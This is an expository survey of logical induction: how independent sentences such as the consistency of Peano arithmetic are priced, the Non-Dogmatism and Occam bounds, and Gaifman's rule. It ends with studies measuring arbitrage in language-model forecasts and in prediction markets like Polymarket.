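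*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that make decisions instead of setting prices. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis repeatedly promises more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if its promises prove too high. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t) on round t, the agent can run in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes.

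This does not establish how soon the agent makes good decisions. Suppose it must repeatedly choose between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to take the 0.6, but it may first choose badly for any finite length of time. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer to approximately solve any given problem.

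Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, does give an explicit limit on errors, for a predictor that sees a sequence of bits one at a time. It measures errors by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the bit that occurred. The predictor's total log-loss can exceed that of any rival forecaster in a broad class by at most

(K + C) × ln 2,

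where K is the length in bits of the rival's shortest description and C is a constant. This holds for every sequence and after any number of bits.

If K + C is 100, for example, the limit is about 69.3. Suppose that on some rounds the rival gives the correct bit a probability of 90 percent and the predictor gives it 50 percent, and that they agree on all other rounds. Each disagreement adds about 0.59 to the predictor's loss relative to the rival's, so there can be at most 117 of them. As with LIA, this limits the number of errors but does not give the date of the last one.

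The predictor has two advantages over a logical inductor. It learns each answer before making its next forecast, and it can consult a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of randomized programs, including programs that consult the same device. A program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but the rate of convergence is not known.

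For some kinds of sentences, one may be able to limit the wait for a proof instead. If a program is known to stop within a million steps, one can calculate the length of a proof that records its run. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses an open problem of this sort about programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result about what a theory can prove about its own proofs, shows that two such programs can cooperate. Levine asks how long the necessary proofs must be. A polynomial limit on their length, with explicit constants, would let one calculate how much proof search is enough. Levine suggests that until a program finds a proof, it could use a logical inductor's prices to judge how likely the other is to cooperate.

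## Sentences that are never proven or refuted

An independent sentence is never proven or refuted, but its price still converges, and theorems limit where it can settle. Limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so if "φ or ψ" is proven, the limiting prices of φ and ψ must add up to at least a dollar, even if both sentences are independent. The limiting price of an independent sentence is also strictly between zero and a dollar, even if the sentence is a universal claim and every case of it is a theorem. Within these limits, the logical induction criterion leaves a great deal open.

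### How a theorem moves an independent sentence

The axiom of choice is independent of ZF, the other standard axioms of set theory. Together with ZF, it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which states that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* mentions this implication as a real case where a theorem may lower someone's belief in an independent sentence.

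Suppose the axiom costs 60 cents, the paradox costs 50, and the combination "the axiom is true and the paradox is false" costs 20. The proof rules out that combination. A reasoner who conditions on the proof is left with 80 cents' worth of possibilities. The axiom is true in 40 cents' worth of them, and the paradox is true in 50 cents' worth. The axiom drops to 40/80, or 50 cents, and the paradox rises to 50/80, or about 63 cents.

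Learning that A implies B tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B. A person who chooses which theorems to prove can exploit this by picking many surprising consequences of A, one after another. The same essay argues that this can push a coherent reasoner's probability for some sentence arbitrarily far up or down if the reasoner simply conditions on each theorem.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a probability distribution that resists this. It treats the truth as the result of drawing sentences at random, so every undecided sentence keeps some fixed chance of being drawn next as true and some fixed chance of being drawn next as false. No choice of proofs can push the sentence's probability past those limits. Logical inductors have a similar protection, since an independent sentence's limiting price is strictly between zero and a dollar, whatever order the theorems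 are listed in. But the criterion doesn't require the limit to be the same for every order.

### A trader that buys at ever lower prices

The Non-Dogmatism theorem guarantees that P_∞(φ) is above 0 if the theory does not refute φ, and below 1 if it does not prove φ.

To prove the first half, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that starts with one dollar. It spends 50 cents on φ when the price falls below 1/2, another 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, always using half of what it has left. It gets at least one share each time.

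| Price falls below | Total spent | Shares held, at least | Profit if φ is true, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $0.50 | 1 | $0.50 |
| 1/4 | $0.75 | 2 | $1.25 |
| 1/8 | $0.875 | 3 | $2.125 |
| 1/1,024 | just under $1 | 10 | just over $9 |

If the price went to zero, the trader would make infinitely many purchases and never lose more than a dollar. Since the theory does not refute φ, some plausible worlds always make φ true, and in those worlds the trader's profit would grow without bound. So the price cannot go to zero.

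The second half uses a trader that sells as the price approaches a dollar. Selling a share at 50 cents risks 50 cents, selling one at 75 cents risks 25, and selling one at 87.5 cents risks 12.5, so the total risk again stays below a dollar.

For LIA, the cap on profits lets us calculate a floor for the price of φ. Suppose the trader at position 10 on the list waits for a very low price q and then spends 50 cents on φ. If φ is true, the trader's profit is 0.5/q − 0.5 dollars, which must stay below $6,144. The price therefore cannot stay below about 1/12,000 of a dollar long enough for this trader to finish buying.

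Statisticians have an older rule, which Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell, against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods, because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from either value. Logical inductors break Cromwell's rule, since one can set all their prices to zero on any given day, but Non-Dogmatism guarantees that they recover.

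### Higher floors for simpler sentences

How far from zero the limiting price must stay depends on how complicated the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, where programs must mark their own end. By the Occam Bounds theorem, every logical inductor has a positive constant C such that

P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not refute φ, and

P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ.

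Each extra bit needed to describe a sentence halves the guaranteed distance between its price and zero or a dollar. A sentence that takes 30 bits to describe has a price floor 1,024 times lower than one that takes 20 bits.

A single trader can enforce the floor for all sentences at once. It runs more and more programs, and whenever a program of length L prints a sentence, it sets aside 2^(−L) dollars for that sentence. Because programs mark their own end, these amounts add up to at most one dollar. If the price of φ falls to a thousandth of 2^(−κ(φ)), the money set aside for φ would buy a thousand shares. The trader keeps some of each amount in case the price falls further. If no constant C worked, the trader could make arbitrarily large profits in plausible worlds while risking only a dollar.

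These bounds are too weak to guarantee a positive probability for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice). Suppose a logical inductor over pure logic has a symbol for set membership that no axiom describes. If it treated each axiom of ZFC as a separate coin toss, the first ten would all be true with a probability of about one in a thousand, and the probability for all of them would be zero. The Occam bounds rule out a fall this fast, because a short program can print the first n axioms as one sentence when given n, and n takes few bits to write. But the lower bound for that combined sentence still approaches zero as n grows, so the bounds would allow a slower fall to zero.

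By the Uniform Non-Dogmatism theorem, if a program can list a set of sentences that are together consistent with the theory, their limiting prices all stay above the same positive number. Applying the theorem to conjunctions of ZFC's axioms gives ZFC as a whole a positive probability, provided ZFC is consistent.

### Seeing every case of a universal claim

Uniform Non-Dogmatism also lets a market generalize from examples. Let B be a property of numbers that the axioms do not mention, and let L be the value that the limiting price of "B(1) and B(2) and … and B(n)" approaches as n grows. The theorem implies that L is above zero. The amount by which each added case lowers the price shrinks toward zero, so the price of the next case, given all the earlier ones, approaches a dollar.

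The universal claim "B(x) for every x" behaves differently. Let U be its limiting price. Its price conditional on the first n cases approaches U/L as n grows. If L is 40 cents and U is 30 cents, seeing more cases raises its price from 30 cents toward 75 cents, but no higher.

U is always less than L. Conditioning on all the cases produces a logical inductor over a theory with those cases as axioms. Even this larger theory cannot prove the universal claim, because a proof can use only finitely many axioms, and finitely many cases do not imply the rest. By Non-Dogmatism, this inductor's price for the universal claim must then stay below a dollar.

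A world can make B true for each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, yet make the universal claim false. This is possible because the axioms cannot guarantee that these are the only numbers. Some worlds consistent with the theory also have nonstandard numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones, and B can fail for one of these.

Each new case rules out the worlds where that case fails, but never the worlds where B fails only at a nonstandard number. So a trader that keeps buying the universal claim at 75 cents always has all its money at risk, and nothing forces the price up.

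The same applies to arithmetic claims whose cases a computer can check, such as the claim that a certain program never halts. If such a claim is independent, it must be true, because a counterexample would refute it. Its price still stays below a dollar forever. Anyone who knew that the claim was independent would know that it was true, but the theory cannot prove its independence, because it could then prove the claim.

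### The consistency of Peano arithmetic

The best-known example is the sentence stating that no proof in Peano arithmetic ends in a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. But for any particular number N, it can prove that no proof of N or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction, by checking every string up to that length.

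Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The sentences "there is no contradiction within f(n) symbols" are all theorems, and each is quick to write down. So by Provability Induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. This holds even for f(n) = Ack(n, n), although checking the sentences would soon take far longer than any computer could run.

The price of full consistency stays strictly between zero and a dollar. If it approaches 70 cents, the other 30 cents belongs to worlds where a contradiction exists but its length is a nonstandard number. The market's prices agree with the laws of probability because, for every N, the sentence "there is a contradiction, but it has more than N symbols" also has a limiting price of 30 cents.

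Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor stays uncertain about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, because a non-standard number could encode a proof of a contradiction. They say this doubt is necessary because conditioning should work on any sentence consistent with the theory, including the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If the price of that claim went to zero, prices conditional on it might not be well-behaved.

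A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic also learns that stronger theories such as ZFC have no contradiction within f(n) symbols, assuming they are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues call these results unimpressive on their own, because a program that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would do as well. But for an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor also learns to distrust the nth theory by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction in that theory is very long. The simpler program would trust each theory until it found a contradiction.

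Programs that never halt are another example. If the theory cannot prove that such a program runs forever, the price of "it halts" has a positive limit, but the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero.

Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom makes its price go to a dollar. But by Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the price of the sentence asserting that consistency does not go to a dollar.

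### Gaifman's demand

In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed a stricter rule, under which U = L. The probability of a universal claim should equal the limit of the probability that its first n cases are all true. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) develops probabilities that follow this rule. It shows that if a universal claim about the whole numbers starts with a positive probability, its probability approaches U/L = 1 as more of its cases are observed to be true.

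Gaifman's rule is natural if every object has a name. Mercier and colleagues show that it follows from the assumption that every world contains only the named objects, such as 0, 1 and 2. That assumption excludes nonstandard numbers. They prove that, as a result, only one set of coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic satisfies the rule, and it gives every true sentence a probability of 1 and every false sentence a probability of 0.

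The proof adds one layer of quantifiers at a time. The theory proves or refutes any sentence that a finite calculation can check, so those sentences already have the right probability. Every case of a true universal claim about such sentences has probability 1, so Gaifman's rule gives the claim probability 1. A false universal claim has a case with probability 0, so it gets probability 0 too. The same reasoning then covers sentences with two layers, such as "for every x there is a y", then three, and so on.

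Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. If a program's outputs converged to these probabilities, a formula describing the program and its limit would define truth, so no program's outputs can converge to them. A logical inductor's prices are computable and become coherent in the limit, so their limits must break Gaifman's rule.

A weaker requirement is certainty only about true universal claims whose cases a computer can check. Will Sawin and Abram Demski considered this requirement at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that a computable reasoner that meets it and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)".

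At least one true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y" must have a limiting probability of exactly zero. If a sentence of this form is false, there is some x for which no y works. The claim that no y works for this x is a true universal claim, so its probability goes to 1, and coherence sends the probability of the original sentence to 0. If every true sentence of this form had a positive limit, then a sentence of this form would be true exactly when there is some positive level and some day after which its probability never falls below that level. This would give a mechanical way to turn every "for every x there is a y" into an equivalent "there is an x such that for every y", and computability theory shows that no program can do that.

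Becoming certain that a true sentence is false would violate Non-Dogmatism, since a sound theory never refutes a true sentence. A computable reasoner of this kind cannot both become certain of all true universal claims and keep an open mind about everything unrefuted. Logical inductors keep an open mind, and so avoid becoming certain that some true sentence is false, but this leaves them permanently in doubt about the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which can look like a defect.

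### How much the criterion leaves open

Within these limits, one can choose the limiting price of an independent sentence almost freely. Let φ be independent and let a be any rational target price strictly between 0 and 1. Add one extra trader to LIA's TradingFirm, with no budget limit, that buys a − p shares of φ at price p, where a negative number means a sale. On each order it gains

(a − p)(1 − p) if φ is true, and −(a − p)p if φ is false.

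The average of the two, with weight a on the first and 1 − a on the second, is (a − p)², which is never negative.

MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below a dollar, and the other accounts together lose at most two dollars. The extra trader's total gain is therefore below three dollars whether φ is true or false, so the values of (a − p)² add up to less than 3. The price must approach a, and it can differ from a by 10 cents or more on at most 299 days. By the same calculation, the extra trader can lose at most 3a/(1 − a) dollars if φ is false and 3(1 − a)/a dollars if φ is true. The firm's total losses are still limited, so the proof that no efficient trader can exploit the market still works.

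One can build a logical inductor whose price for the consistency of Peano arithmetic approaches 99 cents, and another whose price for it approaches one cent. Both satisfy the logical induction criterion. In the limit they agree on every theorem and every refuted sentence, and no proof will ever show that either is wrong about consistency.

The limiting price of an independent sentence resembles a prior probability, the opinion that someone holds before seeing evidence. *What are universal inductors again* illustrates this with a universal inductor, which is a market for endless strings of bits. Assigning a bit to each sentence of a theory and conditioning on the bits for the proven sentences gives a logical inductor over that theory. The theorems rule out some strings, and the starting market largely determines how the weight is divided among the rest.

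Not every coherent set of prices can be the limit of a logical inductor. A comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out that there are only countably many programs, so only countably many logical inductors and limits. But two limits that price φ differently, say at 30 and 60 cents, have uncountably many weighted averages, one for every real number in between, so most of these averages cannot be limits.

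The criterion also constrains how prices reach their limits. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a trader could exploit a market that posted all of a logical inductor's limiting prices every day from the start, even though those prices are coherent and already final.

The argument uses a tree of independent sentences. Level m has 2^m sentences, exactly one of which is true. The prices on a level add up to a dollar, so at least one sentence on level m costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars. Each day, a trader sells whatever it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next sentence in the tree. If prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never risks more than a dollar. When it reaches such a sentence on level 20, its dollar buys at least 1,048,576 shares, which are worth over a million dollars in some plausible world. On later levels, the possible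 value of its shares has no upper limit. In a real logical inductor, prices keep moving, so the trader can lose money each time it sells.

The essay takes this as a sign that the criterion may be too strict. In any given world, the trader's holdings are worth −1 dollar on most days and peak only rarely, and no program can describe a world where the peaks keep growing. The essay suggests two ways to relax the criterion by changing what counts as exploitation. One would count unlimited profit only if it occurs in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the trader's value to grow toward infinity and stay high.

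A reply to the essay corrects the essay's example of a tree, which uses statements about the consistency of ever stronger theories. Some branches of that tree are contradictory, because the consistency of a stronger theory implies that of a weaker one. Self-referring sentences avoid this problem. The reply also sketches a trader that would defeat constant prices even under the second proposal. For each n, the trader spends 2^(−n) dollars on the conjunction of the first n sentences, at a price of at most 2^(−n). Each purchase yields at least one share, so if all the sentences are true, the trader's value grows without limit and never falls back.

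Relaxing the criterion may matter less than it seems. Unpublished work, with a proof largely due to Sam Eisenstat, reportedly shows that a weaker criterion can allow constant prices, but only for some lists of proven sentences, because any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for every possible list also meets the original one.

### Betting on truth instead of proof

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) criticizes the usual way of betting on questions with no fixed date for an answer. Prices in such markets often end up reflecting the chance that someone will prove a claim rather than the chance that it is true. The paper accepts that logical induction avoids this by using plausible worlds, which give value even to unprovable sentences, but objects to it on other grounds.

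In logical induction, the prices of individual cases such as P(3) only partly constrain the price of "there is an x such that P(x)". The theory proves that P(3) implies the existence claim, so in the limit the existence claim's price cannot be lower than P(3)'s. But it can stay above the price of any finite disjunction of cases, because the x might be nonstandard. Gaifman's rule would close this gap.

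Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's other main objection is that a logical inductor assumes its theory, so it provides no reason to trust Peano arithmetic. They would like the reason to be that traders who rely on the theory make money.

Some claims are easy to bet on without a theory. A share in "this program halts" can pay a dollar when the program halts. A share in "this program never halts" can pay a dollar immediately, but the holder must return it if the program halts. Under the second rule, someone who holds a share in the consistency of Peano arithmetic keeps the dollar forever if the theory is consistent, and nonstandard numbers don't affect the payout.

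Claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y" are harder. Checking only numbers up to t on day t, and letting t grow, can give the wrong answer. For example, the false claim that some number x is at least as large as every number y appears true every day, because x = t works among the numbers up to t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can approach the right value for all sentences with four alternating layers of quantifiers. The argument about "for every x there is a y" shows that this is already impossible with two layers.

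One proposal, based on the work of logician Jaakko Hintikka, turns each sentence into a game between a Verifier, who tries to make the sentence true, and a Falsifier, who tries to make it false. At each "there is", the Verifier picks a finite set of numbers to try, and at each "for every", the Falsifier picks a finite set of numbers to test. When no quantifiers are left, a calculation decides who wins a dollar. For the claim that for every number there is a larger prime, the Falsifier might pick 100 and the Verifier might answer 101.

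A share in "there is an x such that P(x)" is then an option, because its holder can exchange it for a share in any finite disjunction of cases, such as "P(3) or P(8)". A share in "for every x, P(x)" is an obligation, because the other side chooses the cases. The market price is what traders will pay to play the Verifier's side.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state that the price approaches a dollar if some program can win as Verifier against every program that plays Falsifier, and zero if some program can always win as Falsifier. This cannot be right for all sentences if the prices are computable. When "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)" is true, a Verifier can win by trying one y after another until it finds one that works. When it is false, a Falsifier can win by naming an x that has no such y. The prices would therefore converge to the truth for every sentence of this form, which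 is impossible for computable prices.

The gap seems to come from the timing of moves. The rules let a player pass indefinitely, so a losing player can delay forever and the winner never collects. A deadline would prevent this, but a Verifier would then lose on true sentences when y takes too long to find.

Even without this problem, the game would not reward every true sentence. For every program, there is a step s such that the program either halts by step s or never halts. Peano arithmetic proves this easily, so the sentence's price in a logical inductor approaches a dollar. In the game, the Falsifier names a program and the Verifier has to name a suitable s. A Verifier that could do this for every program would solve the halting problem, so no program can always win as Verifier. No program can always win as Falsifier either, because whichever program it names, some Verifier has the right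 step built in. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their theorem gives no price for sentences like this, where neither side has a winning program.

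## What finite markets and forecasters have shown

Theorems about logical inductors describe what happens in the limit, but experiments can cover only a finite number of questions and days. Programmers have run the algorithm on a few sentences, and researchers have measured how much an arbitrageur could earn from language models' forecasts and from betting market prices. These forecasters and markets are not logical inductors, though arbitrage against them works the same way. Removing the arbitrage makes probabilities consistent with each other but can make them more or less accurate.

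### Running the algorithm on a few sentences

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* implements LIA, and is written for simplicity rather than speed. Its sample run prices a few sentences about the colour of the sky over two updates. After the first update, "the sky is blue" costs a dollar and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs nothing. A trader could sell the first, take the second for free, and gain at least a dollar in every plausible world. The program may still be correct, because a logical inductor can set any prices on finitely many days.

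LIA works through a list of all efficient traders, which would take too long even for a small test, so the program's user supplies the traders instead. In one example, the only trader buys "Socrates is a man" whenever it costs less than 80 cents. The program looks for prices, such as 80 cents, at which this trader earns almost nothing. The price of "Socrates is mortal" can be anything, because the trader doesn't bet on it. One sentence's price affects another's only if some trader on the list connects the two sentences.

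The search for prices limits how many sentences a run can include. If the program tried only whole-cent prices, it would have to consider about a million combinations for three sentences and about 10^20 for ten. Runs this small can confirm that the algorithm works as described, but they can't show how quickly its prices converge.

### Measuring arbitrage in forecasts

A language model can assign probabilities to far more questions than LIA can, because it answers each one directly. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, for the probabilities of logically related events, then calculated how much an arbitrageur could earn by trading at those probabilities.

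Their method treats each answer as the opening price of a market maker that changes its price as people trade. If the price never moved, an arbitrageur could make unlimited money from even a tiny inconsistency, so the profit would not measure how large the inconsistency was. Here, a trader who moves a price from p to q earns

log q − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it does not.

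The arbitrage score is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. If a model gives an event a probability of 50 percent and its negation 60 percent, the trader does best by moving these to about 45 and 55 percent, which earns one cent whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a score of one cent or more as a failure. Answers of 89 percent and 1 percent also miss the correct total of 100 percent by ten points, but they score nearly six cents because the method penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

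The researchers compared these scores with accuracy on two sets of questions about events after the models' training data ended. One set had 242 questions that resolved between May and August 2024, taken from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The other had 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles that summer. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25.

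The table lists the ten rules and shows how often the model o1-mini failed each one on the questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns give the correlation between arbitrage and Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | What must hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
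|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits that P and Q set | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits that P and Q set | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
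| And–or | P + Q = "P and Q" + "P or Q" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = "P and Q" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same, with three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of P given Q and P given "not Q" | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

With all ten rules combined, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of this to stronger models doing better on both, so the correlation doesn't show that consistency makes a forecaster accurate.

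These tests differ greatly from logical induction. The questions are about world events rather than theorems, the model answers each one separately, and there is only one day of prices. A logical inductor could fail all ten rules on any given day, so we can't infer from the failures whether a forecaster's errors would shrink over time.

### Removing the arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency itself helps by building a forecaster that corrects its own answers. It asks GPT-4o-mini the original question and some related ones, calculates the prices an arbitrageur would move the answers to, and returns the new price for the original question. The next table shows the results on news questions after four rounds of correction.

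| Rule used for correction | Arbitrage on that rule | Average over all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 cents | 0.185 |
| Negation | 3.6 cents, down to 0.4 | 4.6 cents | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 1.3 cents, down to 0.2 | 2.6 cents | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 3.6 down to 0.3, and 1.3 down to 0.1 | 3.1 cents | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 1.5 cents, down to 0.7 | 1.7 cents | 0.173 |

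Each correction made the forecasts more consistent with the rule it targeted. But correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and raised the arbitrage on the conditional rule from 6.2 to 13.1 cents. Correcting for paraphrase or expected evidence made the forecasts slightly more accurate.

A correction can make an individual forecast worse because it guarantees an improvement only in the combined score of the related questions. Suppose a model gives P a probability of 10 percent and "not P" 60 percent. The arbitrageur moves these to about 21 and 79 percent. If P turns out to be false, the correction has improved the forecast for "not P" but worsened the one for P.

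### Newer models

Training a model to forecast can also change its consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the same ten rules to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after such training, using a set of questions from Paleka and colleagues about events up to 2028. Arbitrage fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent on the "and" rule, but rose on the negation rule. Many of these events have yet to be decided, so the result measures only consistency.

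Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on stock returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, which made 14 questions per stock and day. They calculated the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. One model gave a probability of 40.00 percent to a small fall, 38.33 percent to a small rise, and 81.67 percent to "one or the other". An arbitrageur who buys a third of a share in the small fall and in the small rise, and sells a third of a share in "one or the other", makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

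The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, but the models differed much more in consistency than in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent.

Incoherence increased when they added questions about combinations of two stocks' returns or about returns on several days, and when they kept the number of questions the same but made the logical links between them richer. A model can therefore give consistent answers about one stock that don't fit its answers to questions combining that stock with another. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise incoherence tenfold.

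Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of reconciling forecasts. They took 1,587 questions from mid-2026 and had a language model write related questions for each, such as its negation or a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model with access to news search, forecast every question separately and wrote out its reasoning. The table shows how each method changed the results.

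| Method | Inconsistency among alternatives | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −42% | −6.6% |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | −100% | +4.0% |
| Ask a trained language model to reconcile them | −86% | −9.3% |

Two of the methods removed all inconsistency, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The trained model was the most accurate even though it left some inconsistency. It was trained on the outcomes of earlier questions and given the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3 percent to 2.7 percent. Logic can show that two forecasts conflict but not which one should change, and the reasoning probably helped the model adjust the right one.

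The training method in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) comes closer to the idea behind logical induction, because it penalizes a language model for the profits of a simulated arbitrage trader. It also trains the model to give accurate probabilities to statements whose truth is already known. The trained model was more consistent than a control and answered more factual questions correctly. When the researchers trained another model without the arbitrage penalty, they found that much of the improvement on negations came from the known answers rather than the trader. Those answers also teach the model facts, so its higher accuracy may not come from the trader either.

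### Gaps between related contracts on betting markets

On prediction markets, real traders can profit from inconsistent prices. On the website Polymarket, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens (YES) or if it does not (NO). *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimated that traders made about $39.6 million there from arbitrage between April 2024 and April 2025. About $10.6 million came from YES and NO shares in the same event, and about $29 million from sets of events of which exactly one had to happen.

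Only about $95,000 came from logical links between separate markets. For example, one market was on who would win the US popular vote, and another was on whether the popular vote winner would become president. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search more than 46,000 pairs of election markets for such links, and confirmed 13 by hand. The model's answers were unusable for about a tenth of the pairs, so the search may have missed some links. In logical induction, by contrast, the list eventually includes every link provable in the theory.

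The $29 million is also uncertain, because Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases that could be many minutes apart, so a price that moved between two purchases could look like arbitrage. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only trades with clearer evidence of a completed arbitrage. They found $291,424 for the same period, about a hundredth of the earlier estimate for this kind of trade.

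Gebele and colleagues also found that gaps were more common when traders had to wait for their money. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen. A NO share in A and a NO share in B together pay one dollar if A or B happens and two dollars if C happens, the same as one dollar in cash plus a YES share in C. Polymarket lets traders exchange the two NO shares for the cash and the YES share at any time, but it doesn't offer the reverse exchange. Someone who buys YES shares in A, B and C for a total of 95 cents must therefore hold them until the event ends to collect the dollar.

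In logical induction, those three shares count as a dollar immediately, so the trader can use the profit to support new bets. Polymarket works more like this for NO shares than for YES shares. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 gaps that traders would have needed the missing exchange to close and 36 that they could close with the existing one. On an earlier version of Polymarket, which offered neither exchange, the two kinds of gap were about equally common. Other things changed between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't prove that the exchange caused the difference.

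Of the 624 gaps in the duration analysis, 366 stayed open for more than 50 minutes. Among the rest, the median duration was 16 seconds for gaps that required the missing exchange and 8 seconds for the only five that did not.

It is harder to tell who closed the gaps, because a gap can disappear when someone cancels an order or places an ordinary bet, as well as when an arbitrageur trades on it. The profits are easier to trace, and a few accounts earned a large share of them. Saguillo and colleagues found that ten accounts made about a fifth of the total, and they describe the behaviour of some of the largest accounts as bot-like. Gebele and colleagues found that ten addresses earned about three-quarters of the profit from Polymarket's exchange tool. The median profit per exchange fell from about a dollar in mid-2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, which suggests growing competition.

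Basketball games show more clearly how quickly news about one contract affects the price of another. A team that wins by at least two points also wins the game, so a contract on the two-point win should never cost more than a contract on the win. The two contracts trade separately on Polymarket. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) compared their prices during 173 games in February and March 2026 and found 290 gaps that a trader could have exploited, mostly in the last minutes of play, when a single basket can change the odds sharply. The median gap during play lasted 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1 percent.

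In 77 percent of these cases, few shares were on offer, enough for only 14.8 pairs on average. At a return of 1 percent, that many pairs earn about 15 cents. Cheng and colleagues checked prices only every four or five seconds, so they would have missed most gaps shorter than that. Their figure of 16 seconds measures only how long the two prices conflicted, and both could still have been wrong about the game afterwards.

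These contracts have an obvious logical link and trade on the same website, but prices can disagree for much longer when traders cannot be sure that two contracts mean the same thing. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) found persistent price differences between equivalent contracts on different platforms, even when trading was heavy and the relevant information was public. Each platform writes its own rules for deciding what happened, and no shared system can prove that two contracts are equivalent or let traders cancel one against the other. A logical inductor doesn't have this difficulty once the list contains a proof that two sentences are equivalent.

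*Prediction Markets?* examined the accuracy and consistency of more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, 93 percent of markets on the PredictIt exchange predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. Even the most accurate markets showed little sign of efficient pricing. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities for arbitrage peaked in the two weeks before the vote.
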